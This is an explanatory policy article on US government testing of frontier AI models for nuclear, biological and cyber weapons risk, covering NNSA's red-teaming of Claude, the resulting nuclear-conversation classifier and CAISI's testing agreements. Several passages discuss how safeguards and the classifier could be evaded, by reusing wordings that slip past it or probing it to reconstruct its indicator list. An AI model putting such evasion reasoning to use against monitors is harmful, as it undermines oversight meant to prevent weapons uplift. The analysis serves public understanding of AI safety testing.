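# Government partnerships on weapons-relevant AI testing and the advantage they give large developers

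## Why testing AI for weapons risk depends on governments

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text that include a great deal of physics, chemistry, microbiology and computer security. Governments and AI companies therefore want to know whether a model could help someone build or use a nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical or cyber weapon, and checking for this is called weapons-relevant testing. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable available, do some of this testing themselves and rely on public bodies for the rest. In the United States these are chiefly the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, and a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Britain has its AI Security Institute.

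Critics of these partnerships say that a company working with government testers gets safeguards, a reputation, a voice in policy and eventually contracts that a smaller competitor cannot get. Defenders answer that the testers focus on the most dangerous models, which large companies happen to build. Judging between these views requires knowing what public bodies have that a company cannot buy.

### What a tester has to know

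Much of the work is red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, give the example of a test for whether a model would help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen. The testers might collect questions from specialists, try different prompts, and attempt to get around the developer's safeguards. They want to measure uplift, the help the model gives beyond what a would-be attacker could find elsewhere.

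Someone then has to check the model's answers. Suppose a drinks company keeps its cola recipe secret, and a software firm wants to know whether its model has worked the recipe out. The model produces a sensible list of ingredients and amounts, but thousands of wrong lists would look just as sensible, and nobody at the software firm can tell the difference. A chemist from the drinks company could tell at a glance, but would have to reply carefully, because "right, except for the vanilla" gives away most of the recipe. The software firm could instead mix the drink and taste it, but a firm checking a bomb design can't build the bomb and test it.

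A model can give a dangerous answer without having read any secret. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources alone, and the government classified the result. Zhang and Henderson cite the case in *AI “Born Secret”?* because a model with a physics student's general ability might do the same. An outsider is badly placed to judge whether today's models can do this.

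### Restricted Data

American law adds a difficulty to testing AI for nuclear weapons risk. Officials classify most government secrets under an executive order, and the classification ends automatically at a set date or event unless someone exempts them. Nuclear secrets are classified under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, and stay secret until officials review and release them, as the Department of Energy's *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information* explains. This category, called Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who passes on such data with intent to injure the United States can be imprisoned for life.

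Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it counts as classified from the moment of its creation, even if a private person worked it out without seeing a secret document. Other information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should. The leading case dates from 1979, when the writer Howard Morland pieced together the workings of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public material for a magazine, *The Progressive*. The government conceded that the science was in the public domain but argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had previously disclosed in combination. A judge granted a preliminary injunction against publication. Language models are also good at combining scattered public facts, and Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a developer would be liable if its model did this with nuclear weapons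 information.

That is a prediction from one ruling that binds no other court, and the government's own rules soften it somewhat. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that basic science, including theoretical physics, is unclassified. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private parties generate without a government contract, and the decision must be in writing. So a developer does not automatically commit a crime when its chatbot produces an insight about plutonium. But the developer cannot decide for itself whether the output is classified, and it cannot get an informal opinion. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets they see in the open literature, since the confirmation can do more harm than the original text. A cleared physicist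 who told a company that its model's answer was correct would raise the same problem, because the confirmation can be as sensitive as the answer.

### Clearances and classified computers

The people who can grade the answers need security clearances, which are government decisions that they may see secrets. The Department of Energy issues its own clearances, called L and Q. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a Q clearance corresponds to a Top Secret clearance elsewhere and is required even for Restricted Data at the lower Secret level. A clearance only makes a person eligible, and the holder must also need the particular information for the job. Access to weapon design data is further restricted by numbered "Sigma" categories. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Sigma 1 covers the theory of operation or complete design of thermonuclear weapons, and only people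 approved for that category may see it.

Companies also need approval, called a facility clearance, to handle classified information. Under the industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm cannot apply for its own clearance, so a government body or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks that the firm needs the information for work on a classified contract. The firm needs separate permission to store classified material on its premises. The same rules forbid firms from requesting clearances for staff in advance to build up "a cache of cleared employees". The process can be long and costly for a small firm, but the main obstacle is that the government has to want something from the firm first.

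Anything in electronic form that contains or reveals classified information is itself classified. A tester may type a secret into a prompt, or the model may produce one in reply, so the work cannot run on a company's ordinary servers. The model has to run on a system that the government has approved for classified use, where the developer's uncleared engineers cannot read the questions or the answers. Such arrangements are recent. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed its work with the NNSA was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

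Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that building tests on classified material at scale is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material. This barrier also seems to have influenced what researchers study. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025) observed that the AI community had discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones, and suggested that the perceived need for classified access might be a reason.

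In 2025 the Vienna centre ran workshops with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) sums up the experts' view that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. If they are right, a developer without access to NNSA testers lacks something that only the government can supply, but it may not be what most reduces the risk of a nuclear attack. The workshops avoided the secrecy problem by covering the theft of material and the sabotage of facilities instead of weapon design. Even then, the Forum found that classified details of security arrangements were a significant barrier for companies trying to design tests.

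### How biology differs

In biology, the relevant knowledge is mostly public. Journals and textbooks describe how pathogens behave and how laboratories grow and modify them. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, because a large share of the useful tests cover unclassified matters, such as how well a model guides a user through a laboratory method and helps when it goes wrong. University groups and private testing firms can write such tests.

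People who have spent years in the laboratory know which steps defeat beginners and whether a model's advice would get them past those steps, but few have worked with the most dangerous organisms. Governments also have information about would-be attackers, from intelligence work, that no scientist can look up. And they can give legal cover. A company that wanted to verify a model's instructions by experiment might have to handle organisms that the law restricts, and even a written answer key could be a hazardous document. A rich company can close part of this gap by hiring virologists, but it cannot buy weapons designers' secrets or intelligence reports.

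Testing a model's knowledge may also be more informative in biology. The Forum's experts found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful apart from the physical systems an attacker must overcome, and contrasted this with biology and chemistry. If they are right, a model's knowledge matters less in the nuclear field, where companies depend most on government secrets, than in biology or chemistry.

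One reason for outside testing in any field is that a company has an interest in the results when it tests its own product. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a private tester who relies on AI companies for income has a milder version of the same problem. They cite a review of nine auditing regimes in other industries, where public bodies, or private auditors appointed by them, tended to take a larger part when the risks were high and the information sensitive. Companies need governments for nuclear tests because of secrecy, but independence would be a reason to involve governments even if nothing were secret.

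### What a partner might gain

In economics, an incumbent advantage is a benefit that established firms have and newcomers cannot get on similar terms. A testing partnership could create one in four ways.

The most direct advantage for a developer is better safeguards or better models. Government testers who find a weakness can help to fix it. The NNSA, for example, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a classifier, an AI system that separates harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Developers also gain credibility when a government supports a claim of safety. Industrial security rules forbid contractors to use their facility clearances in advertising, but companies do publicise their joint projects with agencies. How much credibility these projects add is disputed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's nuclear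 safeguard "security theater", arguing that a model that never saw nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. The obvious reply is that Phillips and Morland worked out bomb designs without access to classified information.

Developers that work with governments on testing may gain a say in how agencies test and where they set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Officials who are new to a technology learn from the companies they work with. The Next Web reported that when the US government drafted an unpublished framework for vetting models in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback on the draft, though the administration said it was talking to many more companies. Testing partnerships may also help developers win defence contracts, because a developer whose staff hold clearances and whose model already runs on a classified system has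 done much of what a defence customer would ask of it.

Some of these gains are easier to share than others. Once the NNSA has written a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that one company can receive, giving it to a second company takes little extra work. Officials' time is much harder to share, and a contract usually goes to one bidder or a few. Giving only one partner something that is easy to copy therefore needs more explanation than giving that partner first access to officials.

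### Capture or scarcity

The critics' theory goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may seek from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Money is often the least attractive because it draws new firms that share it, while control over entry keeps them out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The idea that a regulated industry steers its regulator toward its own interests is now usually called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase does not appear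 in Stigler's article.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added the part that fits AI safety best. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* considers laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them out of conviction. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give the law its moral case and the bootleggers profit, without anyone having to conspire or lie. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

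R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, applies this to AI. It grants that many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere, but argues that the result is still rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. It adds that incumbents have already paid the cost of organising politically. On this reading, a classified test is an unusually effective barrier, because newcomers cannot get past it by working harder.

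The theory has limits. Stigler himself found that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 percent. Economists still argue over how far industry gets its way. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) includes a "skeptical note" by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and Yandle described his own theory as perhaps novel "but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Stigler and Yandle also wrote about binding rules, so their theories may not fit voluntary tests, which keep no one out of the market. That would begin to change if customers, insurers or legislators came to expect a government test before a release.

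Governments could end up working mainly with large developers even without lobbying. Few people hold the right clearance, understand weapons and know how to question a language model, and a thorough test can take them months. Testing a weak model would mostly show that it provides less information than a library. Sensible officials would therefore start with the strongest models, which belong to a handful of large companies. This defence weakens as other developers catch up. Zhang and Henderson accept that backchannel talks may work for a few big laboratories, but they want a clear process for smaller developers as they approach the same level of ability.

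Large companies would come first under either reading, so the fact that they did doesn't help us choose between the two readings. How the government treats the next developer in line is better evidence. If a small company trains a model as strong as one the government has already tested, and gets the same test on request within a similar time, that would favour scarcity. So would a list of partners that grows as the government hires more testers. If the government refuses that company while testing a weaker model from a better-connected one, that would favour capture.

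Evidence could also come from how testing affects the partners. If an agency's findings delay a partner's release or force expensive changes, the agency has kept its independence. If many tests lead to no changes, the evidence would be harder to interpret, because the models may have been safe. That record would be more suspicious if partners had helped write the thresholds, and even more so if they then lobbied to make testing compulsory while other developers had no way to obtain it. For contracts, the relevant evidence is whether agencies held an open competition or bought from a company they already knew.

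Federal rules forbid officials to classify nuclear information in order to restrain competition, but that ban does not limit whose models they choose to test. Agencies also seldom publish the requests they turn down, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a small developer missing from the list of partners was refused or never asked.

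## Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to take part in evaluations with the agency and the Energy Department's national laboratories. For about a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier that identifies conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published a good deal about the classifier but almost nothing about the red-teaming results.

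### Red-teaming in a Top Secret cloud

The testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for ways someone could misuse it, for instance to develop a weapon. Anthropic made the project public in November 2024, when Axios reported that the pilot would run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic had released that model in June, so anything the testers found in those later months came too late to delay its release.

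Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a published list of the subjects on which Claude gave correct answers would help a bomb-maker decide what to ask. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether Claude gave the testers any uplift, or whether Anthropic changed the model because of the tests.

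Because the testers could not type secrets into an ordinary commercial service, Anthropic had to bring the model to them. It used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Amazon had a long lead in this kind of work. In 2013 it formed a partnership with the US intelligence agencies that opened the way for its cloud to hold classified material. Over the following years it built secure computing for the agencies and won contracts ahead of rivals to store secret and top secret data. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes Anthropic's head start at the Pentagon partly to this history.

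Anthropic was easy to test partly because its backer, Amazon, had approved computers, an advantage unrelated to nuclear safety. A developer with an equally strong model but no such backer would have had to find a host with approved computers before NNSA could begin. Amazon rents computing to many customers, so this requirement may delay other developers and add to their expenses more than it excludes them. They would still need a government body that wanted their models on those computers.

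Getting a model onto a classified network also helps a developer sell it. A week before the NNSA project became public, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. No published evidence shows that the NNSA tests contributed to that deal, though both projects relied on the same cloud provider.

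### How the classifier was built

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. The company compares it to an email spam filter that detects harmful nuclear conversations instead of junk mail.

Informed by its red-teaming, NNSA first drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and the company's policy and safeguards teams turned it into a working classifier.

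Checking the classifier was harder because NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations instead. Anthropic generated harmful and harmless test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, then ran them through the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

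The label check requires much less of the government than the red-teaming did. A red-teamer has to know whether an answer about weapon design is correct, while a person labelling prompts only has to judge what kind of conversation each one belongs to. Specialists do this better than laymen, since a question that sounds alarming may come from an ordinary reactor physics course, but they seldom need to know whether a particular number is correct.

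By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on live conversations as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It covered only "a percentage of Claude traffic", and the company did not say what percentage. That percentage matters more than any of the accuracy figures, because if Anthropic screened a random tenth of conversations, the classifier would catch at most about a tenth of the harmful ones, however accurate it was.

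Anthropic reported that, during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged live conversations that were only about current events. An AI system that reviews and summarises several flagged conversations together then correctly sorted these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were deliberately asking worrying questions and did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but the classifier is not publicly known to have caught anyone other than Anthropic's testers.

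### What the test results mean

In the test with invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, missed 5.2 percent, and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, it labelled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first mistakenly described the 5.2 percent as harmless conversations marked harmful, and the outlet later corrected the story.

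Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages allow an estimate. Every error was a missed weapons prompt, and these misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the weapons prompts. About 73 percent of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) therefore concerned weapons. If the total was a little over 300, the whole numbers that fit are 12 misses among about 230 weapons prompts, which leaves about 85 harmless ones.

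If the classifier wrongly flags a proportion p of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of n harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance falls to 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With n = 85, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5 percent. Even if all of the 300 or so prompts had been harmless, the limit would still be about 1 percent.

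A rate of 3.5 percent sounds low, but hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot is trying to build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare without giving a figure. Assume, for illustration, that ten conversations in every million are harmful and that the classifier screens all of them. It would catch between nine and ten of the ten. The number of harmless conversations it would flag alongside them depends on the false-alarm rate:

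| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged, per million | Share of all flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (the upper limit from the test) | 35,000 | about 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about half |

The test result is consistent with every row of the table, and also with a classifier that never raises a false alarm. Anthropic would need about 300,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm to show by testing alone that false alarms do not outnumber correct detections. Live traffic includes that many conversations, but Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate from it.

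The 3.5 percent figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But the calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations, and Anthropic found that they did not. The invented prompts were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Anthropic concluded from the test that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The Middle East episode shows that it can flag some harmless conversations, and that false alarms may come in bursts when nuclear weapons are in the news. Anthropic also did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures overstate the classifier's accuracy.

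The classifier can still be useful, because a flag only starts a review. If the summarising step cleared 99% of false alarms, the worst case of 35,000 would fall to 350, which a small team could read. Anthropic has not said what share the step clears, so the burden on its staff and on innocent users is unknown.

With 12 misses in 230, the true miss rate on prompts of this kind probably lies between 3 and 9 percent. Misses are not independent, because someone who finds a wording that gets past the classifier can use it again. If they were independent, a person who held three separate harmful conversations would escape detection in all three only about once in 7,000 cases. The published test also does not measure how often the classifier catches people who disguise their questions.

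The 96 percent accuracy is the least informative figure, because it depends on the mix of prompts. In the million conversations above, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999 percent accurate.

### What only the government could supply

Any competent developer could reproduce most of the engineering behind the nuclear classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper Anthropic published in February 2025, describes a general method in which the developer writes rules for what is allowed, uses them to generate artificial examples, and trains a classifier on those examples (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic has not said that it trained the nuclear classifier in exactly this way, but NNSA's list could replace the written rules with little change to the rest of the method. Other companies can also generate test prompts, screen live traffic and summarise flagged conversations.

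The red-teaming is at the other extreme, because it needed both cleared weapons specialists and a classified network.

The list of indicators falls somewhere in between. Much of what separates a weapons project from a power station is published, and exporting countries issue public guidelines on nuclear equipment, materials and software that could help to spread weapons. A developer could hire nuclear engineers and former non-proliferation officials to compile a list from this material. The list would probably lack the obscure topics that officials avoid naming in public because they point to advanced work, which is also why they are useful warning signs.

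NNSA could find out fairly easily how much those topics add by running a developer's classifier, built from public sources, on the prompts it had already checked for Anthropic. If the public-source classifier did nearly as well, developers outside the partnership would have lost little on this safeguard. If it did much worse, that would be a strong argument for giving the list to every developer whose models are strong enough to matter. The results would need careful handling, since the prompts that the public-source classifier missed would point towards what the secret knowledge covers.

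### Whether others can use the blueprint

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum and hoped the partnership would become a "blueprint that any AI developer can use". A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

The offer is narrower than that phrase suggests. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Anthropic says it is making the resources available to "other leading AI companies". It also expects those companies to build their safeguards with NNSA, as it did. Checking another company's labels through several rounds would again take up specialists' time, which Anthropic cannot promise on the agency's behalf.

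Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Frontier Model Forum's page on its nuclear work, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, mentions a second developer with a classifier of this kind. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Forum publishes information on nuclear topics only after expert review, and a company might prefer not to disclose which conversations it looks for. Still, the omission leaves the claim of easy adoption without a public example.

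Anthropic has not been the only developer with access to NNSA's classified computers, however. Los Alamos, one of the agency's weapons laboratories, worked with OpenAI to put frontier models on its Venado supercomputer, and the Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes their use there on a classified system. This is not equivalent to the Anthropic project, because using a model for research is different from testing whether it will reveal a bomb design. But the largest practical obstacle to testing another company's model is getting it onto a machine where cleared people can ask secret questions, and NNSA's laboratories have already done that for at least one of Anthropic's rivals. If the agency did not test that company's models as thoroughly as Claude, a lack of suitable computers would be a poor explanation.

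### Objections to bringing companies close to nuclear secrets

Some critics object more to the idea of such partnerships than to Anthropic's head start. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) is mainly about plans to use language models to draft licensing documents for nuclear power plants, but several of its arguments apply to any arrangement that brings nuclear secrets near a commercial model.

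They argue that AI companies lack the experience to classify nuclear secrets or to manage their misuse. In the NNSA project, the agency did the classifying and gave Anthropic a list that officials had prepared for the company. The objection still partly applies once the classifier runs on real conversations, because Anthropic decides which flagged conversations are harmless and would have no reliable way of recognising a real weapons secret in a user's text.

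Guerra and Khlaaf raise a second worry, that models trained on sensitive nuclear data would hold traces of it. They point out that attackers can sometimes recover training data just by studying a model's outputs. They apply this to OpenAI's work with the national laboratories, which in their view requires the company to receive secrets "either through model training or as inputs". Those two routes carry very different risks. Training changes the model, and copies of the changed model may end up anywhere. Typing a question into a finished model doesn't change it, and if the computer belongs to a closed government network, the question stays there. Anthropic describes NNSA's work as red-teaming in a secure environment, which means putting questions to the model. Nothing in that description suggests that Anthropic trained Claude on secrets.

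The classifier does contain some version of NNSA's list, so a person who could test thousands of phrases on it and see which ones it flagged might reconstruct part of what the agency considers worrying. Anthropic describes a system that monitors conversations, and users learn little from it as long as they see no sign that it has flagged them. A version that immediately blocked suspicious conversations would stop more of them but also reveal more of the list.

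Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that no safeguard on a language model is secure, since researchers have repeatedly found attacks that bypass safeguards and work on other models too. If they are right, skilled attackers will get past the classifier. It would still be useful for catching careless attackers and for forcing the rest to get past two separate systems, Claude and the classifier.

Their broadest objection is about power. They argue that companies with access to nuclear know-how, which are also buying nuclear electricity and investing in reactor firms, would acquire public resources that work against the public's interest. On this point, critics of industry influence and specialists in weapons proliferation see the nuclear partnerships in much the same way.

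Khlaaf dismisses the NNSA classifier as theatre. That is consistent with these warnings about companies coming too close to nuclear secrets if the danger comes mainly from handing secrets over. On that view, the government should keep its secrets out of models altogether, which would leave little need for a classifier. The red-teaming addressed whether a model can be dangerous without being given secrets, but its results have been kept secret.

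### What Anthropic gained, and what it could lose

Besides the classifier itself, Anthropic gained a project it could cite. When it later set out its hopes for wider work with the Energy Department on using AI across America's research institutions, it listed the classifier among its past projects with the department, alongside Claude's use at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory. As far as outsiders can see, Anthropic contributed a modest amount of its engineers' time and the computing power needed to screen conversations.

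Such safety testing survived the change of administration, which Axios had questioned in November 2024, and Anthropic and NNSA announced their classifier seven months into President Trump's term. In a separate dispute in February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop immediately and that the Pentagon had six months. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all of its contracts with Anthropic and all of its uses of the company's technology, according to a March article (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

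The order put a safety project at risk because of a dispute about weapons policy, which fits poorly with both of the main theories about these partnerships. If Anthropic had captured the agencies it worked with, that gave it little protection when it fell out with the White House. If NNSA chose its partners purely according to risk, a quarrel over a defence contract gave it no reason to stop testing one of the strongest models in the world.

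Ending the partnership would affect red-teaming more than the list or the classifier. Anthropic already has the latter two, and both should stay useful for years because the signs of a weapons project change slowly. Red-teaming results go out of date with every new model, and a developer that lost access to NNSA's testers could not replace them because nobody else can run the test. It would keep the classifier, which is the safeguard others could most easily copy.

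## The US government's testing agreements with large AI developers

NNSA's red-teaming of Claude covered nuclear weapons and, as far as outsiders know, involved only one company. The Commerce Department's testing centre has signed agreements with five developers. It looks for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and other agencies help with the nuclear ones.

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI (the abbreviation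 used here for all three periods) has never had the power to make a company hand over a model.

### From two partners to five

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to sign memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of how two parties intend to cooperate, with the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models from both companies before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

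The public list of companies stayed at two for twenty months, until CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say what had changed. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a Commerce spokesperson confirmed only that both partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums.

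That same month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July. The agreements seem to have survived, since Quartz (2026), citing The New York Times, still counted all five companies as partners in June. It described Meta as the only major US developer without a deal. Officials were pressing Meta to join, and a company spokesman said "we hope to sign the agreement soon". Meta had released its latest model, Muse Spark, in April, so signing then would have been too late for a test before that release.

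By early December 2026, no testing agreement with Meta, Amazon or any smaller developer had become public. In September, several AI companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, and Amazon attended but did not sign the accord.

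### What the companies agree to

CAISI can examine a partner's model before release, assess it again afterwards and do joint research with the company. NIST did not say in either announcement how long before release a company must provide a model, or what happens if the testers find something alarming. The agreements are voluntary, and NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements", so a partner can apparently release a model despite alarming results.

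Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Public chatbots refuse many dangerous questions, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model can do. Without refusals, they can measure the underlying ability, which is what an attacker would get by tricking the safeguards or stealing the model. A high score on such a version does not show whether the public version is dangerous, so the safeguards have to be tested separately.

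The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, though CAISI's own remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of that remit, but not nuclear weapons. For classified work, CAISI needs agencies with cleared specialists and approved computers, which it reaches through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group.

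The centre set up TRAINS in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises in fields including nuclear and radiological security. Their evaluators may join a CAISI test, and they regularly give feedback through the group.

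TRAINS is probably more useful to a developer than CAISI's own staff. By signing with CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department, a company can hear from weapons laboratories and intelligence specialists it could not hire. A company without an agreement would have to persuade each agency separately to spend time on its model. It is not known how often partners get this help, or whether all five have had a model tested for nuclear risks.

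### How a developer gets in

CAISI has published no criteria for choosing the companies it tests and no procedure for requesting a test. The nearest thing is a form it put online in December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which invites engineers, scientists, guest researchers and non-profit organisations to get in touch. NIST says of testing only that "leading AI companies" work with the centre voluntarily on their most capable models, and it does not define "leading".

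Small organisations can work with NIST in two other ways, but neither gives a small company access to government biologists who would test its unreleased model. The first is the AI Consortium, a research group that develops methods for measuring AI systems. Any organisation can ask to join by sending a letter of interest, which NIST estimates takes five minutes. NIST selects from the complete applications in the order they arrive and reviews new ones about twice a year. Members contribute expertise, data or models. The second is a research partnership. In March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, CAISI partnered with OpenMined, a non-profit that works on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

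Entry to the testing programme seems to depend on conversations between officials and companies. A Commerce spokesman confirmed to reporters that CAISI approaches companies about agreements, and the pressure on Meta shows that officials sometimes take the initiative. A small developer can presumably ask the centre for an agreement, though no such request has become public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out a similar gap in Trump's June 2026 executive order, which lets chosen "trusted partners" use the strongest cyber-capable models early but sets no criteria for choosing them.

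CAISI could easily write a public rule that offers a test to any US developer whose model exceeds a given score on public benchmarks for biology or hacking. It might hesitate because developers would then expect tests, and it may not have enough staff to run them.

### Forty evaluations on ten million dollars

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that their developers had not released. NIST did not break down the total, which may include tests done after release or several tests of the same model, such as separate ones for hacking and biology.

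Outsiders have seen few of the results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's best-known reports since then are about Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and test.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer put this year's figure at about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both accounts imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

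At $10 million a year, the centre would have received about $16.7 million in the 20 months between the first agreements and the May 2026 count. That is roughly $420,000 for each of the 40 evaluations, and the centre's pace was 24 evaluations a year.

The number of developers CAISI can serve with 24 evaluations a year depends on how much testing each one needs. If each company releases four important models a year and CAISI tests each model once, 24 evaluations would cover six companies. But if all 40 evaluations went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the only known partners at the time, each was getting about 12 a year, and at that rate 24 evaluations would cover two companies.

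| Annual budget | Evaluations a year | Developers served, at 4 tests each | Developers served, at 12 tests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (regular funding) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| $15 million (with this year's loan) | 36 | 9 | 3 |
| $20 million (AI Security and Innovation Act) | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| $100 million (draft Great American AI Act) | 240 | 60 | 20 |

The last two rows use sums from bills that Transformer described in July. Neither bill was law at that point, and the one with the larger sum had not been introduced in Congress.

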